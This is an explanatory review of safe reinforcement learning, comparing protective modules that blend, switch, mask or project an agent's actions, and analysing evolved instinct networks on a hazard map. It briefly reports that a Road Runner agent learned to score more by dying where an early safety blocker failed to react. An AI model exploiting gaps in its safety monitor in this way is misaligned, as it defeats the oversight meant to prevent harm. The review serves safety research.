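# Separate safety modules for reinforcement learning agents that adapt to new tasks

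## Why an agent that keeps learning might need a separate safety module

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. In most such agents one network does everything, including avoiding danger. Some researchers instead split the agent into two parts. A task policy chooses actions to earn reward and keeps changing as it learns each new task. A protective module, prepared beforehand, can change or veto those actions for safety.

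### Learning near a drop

Suppose a robot on a raised platform can already drive to one target and now has to learn the way to another, which is close to the edge. Its state is its position and its distance sensor readings, and an action is a short move in some direction. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, so the robot gets a higher total by reaching the target sooner. It isn't given the target's coordinates, so it has to find the target through the reward alone.

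A common way to learn here is the policy gradient. The robot runs a batch of episodes, and the algorithm shifts the weights so that actions followed by a lot of reward become more probable:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the expected total reward, π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and R_t for the reward collected from step t onwards. The method only works if the robot sometimes tries something new, so the network outputs an average move and the agent draws its actual move from a normal distribution around it. The random deviation from the average is the exploration noise.

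The noise in the robot's movements does not depend on how close it is to the edge. Suppose the robot follows a line 10 cm from the drop, its sideways noise has a standard deviation of 5 cm, and it returns to the line before each new step. It then has about a 2.3% chance of going over on any one step, and about a 90% chance over a hundred steps. This robot already has a sensible route, which an untrained robot would lack. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent with no predictive model of its surroundings and no prior knowledge avoids a harmful action only after trying that action or a similar one. In the paper's experiments, certain outcomes in three Atari games were defined as catastrophes, and agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand of them in each game. These failures do no damage in a simulator, but a real robot's first fall may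 destroy it.

### The trouble with a penalty

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for falling. Let the cost c be 1 on a step that breaks the safety rule and 0 otherwise. The robot then learns from r − λc, where r is the task reward and λ is a penalty weight that somebody has to choose.

Choosing a fixed weight for the safety penalty is difficult. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed weights on a simulated task. With a weight of 1, the agent incurred very large safety penalties, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn reward, so any usable weight lay between the two. Part of the difficulty is that the right weight changes during training. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) points out that an agent earns more as it improves, so a penalty large enough for a skilled agent can outweigh a beginner's reward. In the example,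 the robot would learn to stay parked at its starting point, which is perfectly safe but useless.

The penalty weight is still hard to choose. *CSPO* (2026) explains that if the penalty is a smooth function of the excess cost, such as its square, the penalised problem usually matches the constrained one exactly only as the weight goes to infinity. But large weights make the gradient estimates noisier and can make the agent overcautious.

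One way out is to set a limit d on the expected cost J_C and let the weight adjust itself, in the simplest case by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

with η a small step size. The weight grows while the agent is over its limit and shrinks while it is under, a scheme that the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls often the most practical way to train constrained policies. It still needs tuning. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which learns from recorded data, capping the weight at 2 left average costs more than 8 times over the limit in one task and more than 13 times over in another. A cap of 5 cured both, though on tasks where costs were already low a high cap could reduce the reward. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes the usual update as hand-tuned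 and sensitive to noise, and proposes a replacement that estimates disturbances as training goes along. There is also a plainer objection for a robot near a drop: the weight rises only after the robot has gone over budget.

### Budgets and forbidden states

The limit d belongs to a standard formulation, the constrained Markov decision process. Next to the reward, the environment returns a cost at every step, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

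$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

where γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. This is a budget, and it constrains an average. If d allows roughly one step in a danger zone per episode, then a robot that spends a hundred steps there in one episode out of a hundred is within it. The 2017 algorithm from Achiam and colleagues, known as CPO, comes with a guarantee of near-satisfaction of such budgets after each update, but the guaranteed overshoot is √(2δ)·γε/(1−γ)². Here δ limits how far one update may change the policy, and ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. For γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 that comes to about 1,400 times ε, which is not much comfort unless ε is tiny.

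The stricter alternative is a set of states that the agent must never enter. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) used such rules in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, including rules about sequences, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. They also explained why a list of forbidden states is not enough by itself. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, so the agent must also avoid every state from which it can no longer prevent the fall. Working out which states those are takes some model of how the car moves.

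Some constraints fall between these two. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes expected-cost constraints from limits on the probability of a breach, limits that apply state by state, and constraints that hold with probability one. People mix these forms, so it matters which one an experiment uses. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) define a set of unsafe states, which sounds like a prohibition, but they minimise the expected number of steps spent in those states, which is an average. Each of those steps counts as a violation, which is any step in a forbidden state or any forbidden event.

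### What a policy forgets

The robot also has to retain the caution it has learned, and a single network is weak at this too.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) uses a very simple problem to show an agent forgetting to avoid a danger. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 to the left or right each turn, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so higher is better, but a player who goes past the top falls. A standard deep Q-network, which uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action, quickly learned to stay back from the edge. With further training, it began to move right every turn and fell. Lipton and colleagues argue that an agent that has stopped falling also stops collecting examples of falls. As these examples disappear from its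 training data, its estimates near the edge can drift.

Saunders and colleagues found the same effect in Pong, where they had declared a strip at the bottom of the screen off limits. The penalty for entering the strip was larger than any reward the agent could earn in an episode, yet the rate of entries appeared to level off above zero. To find the cause, they counted how often an agent attempted forbidden moves while a second program blocked them. The agent made 0.012 attempts per episode with learning on and 0.003 with learning off. With learning off and the randomness in its choices removed, it made none. Removing the randomness while learning continued did not help (0.079 attempts per episode), so the cause was the continued learning.

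In those experiments the task stayed the same throughout. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) instead put a simulated robot arm through a series of household tasks, during which it must not tip over a coffee mug in the scene. When the arm switched from a tap to a button, violations under CPO spiked, although the safety rule was the same as before. They spiked again when the arm returned to the button later in the sequence. This second spike looks like forgetting, whereas the first could have been due to unfamiliarity with the button.

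The same paper tested a method that adds a safety penalty to the reward and discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It avoided the spike but succeeded at only 14% of the tasks, compared with 85% for CPO. The cost figures should be read with some care, because for most methods the standard deviation over five runs and all tasks exceeded the average. Still, the paper recommends that future methods explicitly retain safety constraints across tasks instead of relying on general protection against forgetting.

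### Fixed instincts, lifetime learning

A separate module is one way to do that. The task policy proposes an action, the protective module passes or alters it, and the agent executes the result. If the module is frozen, meaning its parameters don't change while the agent adapts, retraining the task policy cannot erase what the module contains. The module can also act on the robot's first random moves.

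Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, take the idea from biology. They note that six-month-old infants already fear spiders and snakes, and that rats instinctively avoid a compound in carnivore urine. Evolution supplies these reactions, and learning within a lifetime doesn't change them. Learning uses resources, so evolution favours instinct where the environment is relatively stable and learning where it varies. Grbic and Risi accordingly assume that the hazardous states are the same in every task, as a drop would be for a robot whose targets change.

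Producing an artificial instinct calls for something in the role of evolution, and several designs use meta-training: training over many tasks in two loops. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, gave the best-known version, MAML. In the robot's case each task i is a different target. The inner loop starts from shared weights θ, collects some trajectories and takes one or a few gradient steps. The outer loop collects new trajectories with the adapted weights θ′ and uses them to improve the starting point:

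$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta'_i)$$

L is the loss, here the negative of the expected reward, and α and β are step sizes. Computing the outer gradient requires differentiating through the inner step, which involves second derivatives and becomes impractical when the inner loop is long.

Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect*, replaced the outer gradient with evolution. Each member of a population carries starting weights and settings such as a learning rate, learns each task by ordinary gradient steps, and receives a score. Evolution then selects and mutates the starting weights and discards the learned weights. When a simulated cheetah had to run forwards in some episodes and backwards in others, this method beat the Lamarckian alternative, in which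 offspring inherit the learned weights and the cheetahs got stuck running backwards. Lamarckian inheritance won when the target was a speed that rose in small steps. The running-direction comparison rests on only five evolutionary runs, so it is suggestive at best. Fernando and colleagues concede that MAML needs less data in simple cases.

For safety, the difference in scoring matters more than the difference in data. MAML's outer loop scores only the adapted weights, so a robot that falls forty times while adapting loses no points if it then drives perfectly. In the cheetah experiments, the score was the total reward over the whole period of learning. An evolutionary score also need not be differentiable, so a designer can subtract violations from it. Grbic and Risi did this in 2020, evolving a frozen instinct network alongside the task policy's starting weights.

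### Forerunners, 2016 to 2018

Safety components separate from the policy predate the instinct work. For the slope problem, Lipton and colleagues trained a second network, the fear model, to predict the probability of a catastrophe within a few steps, and subtracted a multiple of that prediction from the learning target. The fear model kept its own store of dangerous states, so its training data always included falls. On the slope, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. In the game Seaquest, agents with a fear model scored higher but did not have fewer catastrophes. The fear model only shapes what the agent learns and cannot stop an action.

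A human watched each of three Atari games for about four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic moves, and Saunders and colleagues trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate those decisions. The Blocker let through no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Pong it also worked unchanged for other agents, including one that had previously been rewarded for entering a forbidden strip of the screen. It did less well in Road Runner, where after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could score more by dying in a corner of the screen where an early version of the Blocker failed to react. Correcting mislabelled training frames cut the death rate by a factor of twenty, but did not eliminate deaths.

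Human time was the other obstacle. The Pong labelling would have taken an estimated 110 days if the agent had already been good at avoiding catastrophes, because examples of them would have been so rare. More recently, *UniIntervene++* (2026) let an agent that learns online together with the policy decide when and how to intervene, and kept the human as a backstop.

Alshiekh and colleagues built a safety filter, called a shield, without any examples of accidents. A safety filter is a module that passes actions it classifies as safe and replaces the others. They computed the shield in advance from a coarse model of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always or never happen. The shield guarantees that the agent follows the rule, however bad its policy is, as long as the model includes everything the real environment can do.

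All three leave two questions open for the robot on its platform. The first is whether the constraints still hold when a new task leads the policy to states and behaviors that nobody prepared the module for. The second is how much reward, or how many targets near the edge, the robot gives up to satisfy the constraints.

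## How a protective module changes an action

The protective module uses a rule to turn the task policy's proposed action into the executed action, which reaches the environment. This rule partly determines whether the robot stays on its platform and whether it reaches its target. Most designs use one of four rules: blending, switching, masking or projection.

The robot near the drop can illustrate all of them. Suppose its action consists of a forward move and a sideways move, each between −0.1 and 0.1 m, and positive sideways moves lead towards the drop. The robot is 0.1 m from the edge, and the task policy proposes (0.08, 0.06).

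### Blending

The instinct network that Grbic and Risi evolved in 2020 has two outputs. One is an action of its own, b. The other is the suppression signal s, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the task policy's proposal a. The executed action ã is a mixture:

$$\tilde a = s\,a + (1-s)\,b$$

In this version, s contains a separate number for each component of the action. With s = (1, 0.25) and b = (0, −0.1), the forward move stays at 0.08 and the sideways move becomes 0.25 × 0.06 + 0.75 × (−0.1) = −0.06. The robot keeps moving forward while moving sideways away from the edge. In the 2021 version, Grbic and Risi used a single number for the whole action. With s = 0.25, the executed action would be (0.02, −0.06), so the robot would move away from the edge at the same speed but forward at only a quarter of the speed.

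The multiplication also scales the exploration noise. If s and b depend only on the state, and the proposal has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the executed action has mean sμ + (1 − s)b and standard deviation sσ. For the robot that follows a line 10 cm from the drop, s = 0.5 and a sideways instinct action of 0 cut the noise's standard deviation from 5 cm to 2.5 cm. This lowers the chance of a fall per step by a factor of about 700, from 2.3% to about 0.003%, because large deviations become much rarer as the standard deviation of a normal distribution shrinks. Over a hundred steps, the lower chance adds up to about 0.3%.

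Some of the effect of blending therefore doesn't require an instinct network. In 2020 Grbic and Risi trained agents without one, and these performed significantly better when their output was halved, which roughly matched the average suppression signal at the start of evolution. The comparison agents also had their output halved, so smaller moves alone can't explain why the agents with instincts did better on the task with hazards.

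The same multiplication limits what the task policy can do. Suppose the system clips sideways proposals to the range from −0.1 to 0.1, and near the edge the instinct network outputs s = 0.5 and b = −0.1. The executed move is then 0.5a − 0.05, which can only lie between −0.1 and 0. The task policy can learn to compensate within this range, for example by proposing 0.1 to make the robot stand still, but no amount of training will let it move the robot towards the drop from that state. In general, the range is 0.2s wide, and freezing the instinct network fixes that width for each state. This limit protects the robot from a badly trained task policy, but it also puts a target 3 cm closer to the edge out of reach, unless the robot can get there through states where the module is less strict.

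### Switching

A second design leaves the proposal alone until it looks too risky, and then discards it. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the rule

$$\tilde a = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(x,a) \le \varepsilon \\ a^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where x is the state and ε is a threshold chosen by the designer. Q_risk is a safety critic, a learned estimate of how likely future violations are after action a in state x. The replacement a^rec comes from a recovery policy, a second policy trained to keep that estimate low.

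Suppose the risk threshold ε is 0.15 and the critic gives the proposal (0.08, 0.06) a risk of 0.22. The recovery policy takes over and might execute (0, −0.1). If the proposal had been (0.08, 0.04), with a risk of 0.14, the agent would have executed it unchanged. Because the module either keeps the whole proposal or replaces it, a 2 cm difference in the proposal becomes a 14 cm difference in the sideways move.

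The critic discounts later violations by a factor γ_risk per step, so the threshold ε isn't quite a probability. If γ_risk = 0.9, a violation that is certain to occur ten steps after the proposed action adds only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 to the critic's estimate. A module with ε = 0.4 would allow that action and intervene only once the violation was eight steps away (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The discount and the threshold together therefore determine how early the module acts. The estimate is an ordinary probability if γ_risk = 1 and episodes end at the first violation.

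The estimate also depends on the protection staying on. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, since the task policy never acts alone. A move towards the edge can get a low risk estimate because the recovery policy would pull the robot back on the next step.

For the task policy, switching is equivalent to a change in the environment's dynamics. Ordinary actions have their usual effects, but pushing towards the edge makes the robot roll backwards. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applies the same rule with a safety critic meta-trained on data from several environments, so the rule doesn't depend on how the critic was trained.

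The fallback doesn't have to be a learned policy either. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys a wider range of methods that replace an unsafe action. Some use a failsafe controller, such as a braking routine, and others choose at random from actions formally verified as safe. Alshiekh and colleagues suggested letting the agent rank several actions. Their shield then executes the highest-ranked safe action, and picks a substitute only if every ranked action is unsafe.

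### Masking

Masking intervenes before the task policy has chosen. It sets the probability of every risky action to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to one:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{m(x,a)\,\pi(a \mid x)}{\sum_{a'} m(x,a')\,\pi(a' \mid x)}, \qquad m(x,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(x,a) \le \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the task policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their estimated risks are 0.4, 0.05 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.15. The module removes the first action because its risk is above the threshold. The other two probabilities add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the three actions new probabilities of 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

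Masking preserves the task policy's relative preferences among the safe actions, so their ratio is still 3 to 2 in this example. Switching to a recovery policy changes that ratio. If the recovery policy always chose the second action because it was the least risky, the agent would execute the three actions with probabilities 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Replacing the unsafe action with a random safe one would give 0, 0.55 and 0.45.

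The same safety knowledge can be used to restrict an agent's choices or to correct them. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres per second while a valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield does not allow the valve to open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A preemptive shield removes "open" from the available actions before the agent chooses, while a post-posed shield replaces "open" with "closed" after the agent chooses it.

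Continuous actions can't be listed and ruled out one by one, so Grbic and Risi described masking as suited to discrete actions. In *Learning to be Safe*, however, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) used sampling to apply masking to simulated robots with continuous actions. They draw k candidate actions from the task policy, discard those above the risk threshold, and pick among the rest with weights that depend on how likely each was under the task policy. Sampling can miss the safe actions. If a tenth of the task policy's draws are safe, the probability that ten draws include no safe action is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Fifty draws reduce this to about 0.5% but require five times the computation.

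For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues proposed a different version that maps the full range of actions onto the safe range. If the full range is −0.1 to 0.1 and the safe range is −0.05 to 0.05, the mapping halves every proposed action, which is the same as blending with s = 0.5 and an instinct action of 0. In the instinct designs a trained network determines these values, but here they come from a verified safe range. The mapping needs a safe set shaped like a box around the centre of the action range, which is a serious restriction near a drop, where all the unsafe moves are on one side.

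The cut-off can also be soft. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reweights the candidate actions according to how their predicted cost compares with the remaining safety budget.

### Projection

Projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposal:

$$\tilde a = \arg\min_{a'} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a' - a\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to } a' \text{ being safe in state } x$$

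In general a computer has to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, reduced this to a few lines of code by learning a linear model of danger. They start from a measured quantity c that has to stay below a limit C, such as a temperature in a data centre. A small neural network g takes the state as input and outputs how strongly each component of the action changes c, so that the next value is approximately c + g(x)ᵀa. The nearest safe action is then

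$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g^\top a + c - C}{g^\top g}\right), \qquad \tilde a = a - \lambda g$$

For the robot, let c be minus the distance to the drop, so c = −0.1, and let the limit be C = −0.05, which keeps it at least 5 cm from the edge. Only sideways moves change this distance, and each metre sideways brings the robot one metre closer to the drop, so g = (0, 1). The proposed action (0.08, 0.06) gives λ = 0.06 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.01 and an executed action of (0.08, 0.05). The forward move is unchanged, and the sideways move is 1 cm shorter. On a slippery patch where the robot slides 1.5 times as far sideways as intended, g would be (0, 1.5), and the largest permitted sideways move would be 0.033.

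The formula assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. Suppose the robot is in a corner of the platform, with a second drop 10 cm ahead and the same 5 cm margin, and it proposes (0.09, 0.06). The forward move exceeds its limit by 0.04 and the sideways move by 0.01. The formula applies only the larger correction and executes (0.05, 0.06), so the robot still ends up 1 cm inside the sideways margin. Dalal and colleagues had no problems at corners in their experiments, and suggested treating the smaller of the two distances as a single quantity in cases where corners might cause problems.

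Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on a ball and a spaceship that had to stay inside walls, in four simulated tasks with ten training runs each. No run with the layer had a violation. Agents that instead learned from a penalty near the walls had many, at every penalty-zone width tested. The layer's model had learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and ten hidden neurons were enough. When the random agent repeated one action throughout an episode, the model's predictions improved but the safety layer got worse. The researchers concluded that varied data matters more than low prediction error.

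These tasks were simple, and the model predicts only one step ahead. A moving spaceship can't stop within one step, so the layer had to start correcting before the ship reached the wall, at a distance set by hand to 5% of the corridor's width. A heavier or faster vehicle would need a larger margin.

Later work found two problems with projection. First, Krasowski and colleagues point out that it moves every unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set. In the example, if the average sideways proposal were exactly 0.05, half of all executed moves would be 0.05. In their experiments, acting on the boundary often left few safe actions for the next step, and the safe set became very small after several unsafe proposals in a row. Second, projection makes different proposals indistinguishable. For example, sideways moves of 0.06 and 0.09 both become 0.05. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025)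 call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. It causes the task policy to lose part of its learning signal.

### What the module has to know

The four rules differ in what information they need, in how they treat safe actions, and in what happens when no action is safe.

| Rule | Input to the module | Effect on actions it classifies as safe | If no action is safe |
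|---|---|---|---|
| Blending (2020) | State | Changes them unless s = 1 | Executes a mixture as usual |
| Blending (2021) | State and proposed action | Changes them unless s = 1 | Executes a mixture as usual |
| Switching | State and proposed action | None | Recovery policy acts anyway |
| Masking | State, with a check of each available action | Makes them more probable | Formula has no answer |
| Projection | State and proposed action | None | Problem has no solution |

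Masking doesn't need the proposed action because it checks every action, or at least every candidate, in advance. The 2020 instinct network doesn't receive the proposed action either, but it doesn't check actions in advance. It outputs one pair of s and b for each state, and that pair has to work for whatever action the task policy proposes there.

Suppose the task policy usually proposes sideways moves of about 0.02 near the edge. An instinct network that outputs s = 0.8 and b = 0 is then good enough, since the executed move is 0.016. If a different task policy proposes 0.1 at the same position and with the same distance readings, the instinct network's outputs stay the same, and the robot moves 0.08 towards the drop. A second such step takes it over the edge. Some outputs, such as s = 0.5 and b = −0.1, are safe for any proposal, but they would turn the first policy's harmless 0.02 into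 −0.04. The outputs of a module that receives only the state must therefore either be safe for the worst proposal or be fitted to what the policy usually proposes.

Evolution can supply such an expectation when the instinct and the policy's starting weights evolve together, and the 2020 results suggest that it did. Grbic and Risi's instinct network allowed an average of 0.05 violations per adaptation run with the policy it evolved with, and 33.4 with a randomly initialised policy. Random policies without any instinct had 75.9, so the module still helped considerably, but 33.4 violations are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that the instinct by itself can steer a random policy away from hazards. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the missing input, because the evolved policy also had an evolved noise level and starting weights suited to the task, and would have been safer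 than a random policy behind almost any module.

In 2021 Grbic and Risi added the proposed action to the instinct network's input. They explained that the earlier network had evolved to expect the policy's behavior around hazards, whereas the new one would have to work with a random policy and possibly a different layout of hazards. Since s now depends on the proposed action, the module can pass an action of 0.02 unchanged and reverse one of 0.1, so blending resembles a gradual form of switching. The executed noise is no longer simply sσ, because s varies from one draw to the next.

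### Leaving safe actions alone

A module is permissive if it blocks few actions that would have been safe. Switching and projection have an advantage over blending because they don't change an action that passes their test. But the test affects permissiveness as much as the rule does. The water tank's shield doesn't let the valve open at 94 litres, even when water is flowing out at 1 litre per second and the level would rise by only 3 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields interfere as little as possible given the model, but the tank's model allows the outflow to be zero. A critic that overestimates risk makes switching or masking block more safe actions, just as a pessimistic model does with a shield.

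Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position. All three methods used the same verified safe states, and each was tested with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. There were no safety violations, as the verification guaranteed. On the quadrotor, replacement by a random safe action earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it intervened less often than projection. Random replacement spreads exploration over the whole safe set, whereas projection concentrates it on the boundary. The result is still a little surprising, since a random action is unrelated to the one the task policy chose.

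It is unclear how far the result carries over, because both tasks are small and the continuous masking was the restrictive box version. Krasowski and colleagues advised against projection unless the designer already has a suitable controller. Newer results are more favorable to projection. Markgraf and colleagues found workable remedies for the loss of learning signal.

### When nothing is safe

A robot that is already sliding towards the drop may have no safe action left. Blending has no special case for this, so the instinct network outputs its usual mixture, which may not be the best available action. Under switching, the recovery policy takes control without a check that its action is below the threshold, so in the worst case one action above the threshold replaces another.

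If the module rejects every candidate action, the masking formula would divide by zero. Srinivasan and colleagues rule this out in their theoretical analysis by assuming that every safe state offers an action leading to another safe state. Their experiments could not guarantee this, so when every candidate was rejected, the agent took the one with the lowest estimated risk. These actions typically steadied the robot but left it little chance of earning reward for the rest of the episode.

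Projection can fail even when a safe action exists, because small numerical errors can make the optimisation problem unsolvable. Krasowski and colleagues encountered this problem and recommend a backup. Some controllers plan several steps ahead, to a region where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. If they can't find a new plan, they follow the previous one until the robot reaches that region or the problem becomes solvable again. Otherwise a failsafe controller can take over.

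A shield keeps the agent away from violations and from states in which one has become unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues find the remaining states by treating safety as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves that the model allows. In each of these states, at least one action is certain to keep the agent among them, and the shield permits only such actions. An agent that starts in one of these states therefore never runs out of safe actions, as long as the model is accurate.

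## Evolving an instinct and a policy together

Blending requires a suitable suppression signal s and instinct action b in every state. In 2020, Grbic and Risi used a genetic algorithm to search for an instinct network that supplies both, along with good starting weights for the task policy. They named the method Meta-Learned Instinctual Networks. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them all, copies the best ones and makes small random changes to the copies. Here each candidate, or genome, contains what an agent has before it starts to learn, and its score depends on how well and how safely the agent then learns.

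### Inside one generation

A genome consists of the initial weights of the task policy, the size of its exploration noise, the learning rate, and the weights of the instinct network. Both networks have two hidden layers of 100 neurons, so the instinct network is about as large as the task policy whose actions it modifies.

The agent faces four tasks, which differ only in the position of the goal. For each task, the algorithm does the following with a genome:

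1. It loads the initial weights into the task policy and the instinct weights into the instinct network.
2. It lets the agent explore for 2,000 steps. The task policy proposes noisy actions, the instinct network modifies them, and the algorithm counts the violations.
3. It updates the task policy once, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy gradient method that limits how far one update can change the policy. The instinct network stays frozen.
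4. It runs one more episode with the updated task policy, this time without exploration noise, and records the total reward.
5. It discards the updated weights.

The fitness of the genome is the sum of the results on the four tasks:

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{4} (R_i + V_i)$$

R_i is the total reward in the final episode of task i, so it measures what the agent has learned. V_i is the (negative) penalty for violations during exploration. Suppose each violation subtracts 10 points, as it does in the reward function. An agent that scores −4 in the final episode of each of four tasks and has one violation during exploration gets −16 − 10 = −26, compared with −16 without the violation.

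Grbic and Risi's pseudocode differs from this description. It sets V to zero once per genome and never resets it between tasks, so the sum would count a violation on the first task four times and a violation on the last task only once. It also adds the number of violations, which would reward them if taken literally. The pseudocode is probably just loosely written.

The population has 480 genomes, and the best 48 become parents of the next generation. The algorithm makes each new genome by copying a single parent and adding random noise to each parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 at first and slightly less in each later generation. The algorithm also keeps one unchanged copy of the best genome.

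Fernando and colleagues discarded the learned weights. This makes sense when goals lie in opposite directions, because a policy that has just adapted to a goal in the top right corner would be a poor starting point for learning to reach a goal in the bottom left.

### A small world with four hazards

The agent moves on a flat map and starts each episode at the centre, (0, 0). The four goals are at (±0.45, ±0.45), and the map also has four hazard zones. The agent can move up to 0.1 in each dimension per step. Both networks receive the agent's position and eight range-finder readings, which give the distance to the edges of the hazard zones.

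Neither network receives the position of the goal, because if the agent could sense it, a fixed policy could reach all four goals without any learning. The agent has to work out from its rewards which way to go. At each step the reward is minus the distance to the goal, with a further −10 if the agent is in a hazard zone. An episode ends when the agent comes within 0.01 of the goal, or after 20 steps.

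The agent starts about 0.64 from each goal, so an agent that never moves scores 20 × (−0.64), or about −12.7, in an episode. Without hazards, an agent driving straight to the goal at full speed would arrive in five steps and score about −1.1. A single step in a hazard zone lowers the score by almost as much as a whole episode of standing still.

Early selection therefore acts mostly on hazard violations. In the later tests, randomly initialised policies without an instinct had about 76 violations in 4,000 steps. At that rate, an agent exploring for 2,000 steps would lose about 380 points per task to violations and about 13 for failing to approach the goal. The first generation does somewhat better because even a random instinct network roughly halves the moves, but the imbalance remains large. In the evolutionary run that Grbic and Risi describe in detail, the early agents avoided all four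 zones and reached none of the goals. Later generations stayed cautious and learned to approach the goals.

On the same map without hazards, meta-training the policy alone produced good agents quickly, and adding an instinct network made it take longer. Grbic and Risi suggest that this is because the algorithm has to optimise two networks at once. With hazards on the map, agents with instincts had higher fitness than those without. Both comparisons use averages over five evolutionary runs.

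### Five agents compared

After evolution, Grbic and Risi tested how well and how safely agents adapted. Each agent explored for about 4,000 steps and then received one PPO update. They compared the full method with a policy meta-trained in the same way without an instinct network, and with plain reinforcement learning from random weights. They also tested the evolved agent with its instinct network turned off, and then with the instinct network kept but the evolved task policy replaced by a randomly initialised one. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

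| Agent | Distance score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct (full method) | −3.9 ± 1.5 | 0.05 ± 0.2 |
| Meta-trained policy, no instinct | −11.3 ± 10.4 | 0.03 ± 0.16 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | −13.3 ± 2.4 | 75.9 ± 48.3 |
| Evolved policy, instinct removed | −8.2 ± 0.37 | 8.6 ± 2.0 |
| Random policy with evolved instinct | −13.7 ± 2.2 | 33.4 ± 6.6 |

The paper calls the distance score an average goal distance, but the map is so small that the score must be a sum over the steps of an episode. Scores closer to zero are better, and an agent that never moved would score −12.7.

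By that standard, plain reinforcement learning achieved nothing with its single update, and it often entered the hazard zones. The full method came close to the goals and almost never entered a zone. The abstract describes the agents as avoiding all collisions. A two-page conference version, *Safer reinforcement learning through evolved instincts* (2020), uses the phrase "minimizing collisions", which fits an average of 0.05 better.

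### Safe exploration without an instinct

The meta-trained policy without an instinct had about as few violations as the full method. Their averages were 0.03 and 0.05, and the difference means very little. An average of 0.03 can't come from 20 whole numbers, so there must have been more than 20 counts. If each repetition covered all four goals, there were 80 counts, and the averages and spreads would fit a total of two violations for the policy without an instinct and four for the full method.

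So the instinct network did not make exploration any safer than meta-training alone had made it. It improved the distance score, because the agents with instincts got much closer to their goals at the same level of safety. Grbic and Risi similarly claim that their method was the only one that both avoided the hazards and closely approached the targets. They conclude more broadly that an instinct network is critical for learning to reach different goals safely, which holds only if agents are judged on both safety and reaching their goals.

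It isn't surprising that a policy can evolve this caution by itself, since evolution tends to build whatever is the same in every task into the starting weights. Fernando and colleagues showed this with networks that had to fit a different sine wave in each task after only five learning steps. The evolved networks produced a sine wave before they had learned anything, and learning only had to adjust it to the task. On the hazard map, the zones are the same for all tasks and only the goal changes, so avoiding the zones can be built into the task policy's starting weights just as well as into a separate network.

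The short learning period probably strengthened this effect. Fernando and colleagues cite an older digit-recognition experiment in which the amount of learning per lifetime affected how much evolution improved the starting weights. With a lot of learning, a network could do well from almost any starting weights, so there was little selection for good ones. An agent that gets a single update depends heavily on its starting weights.

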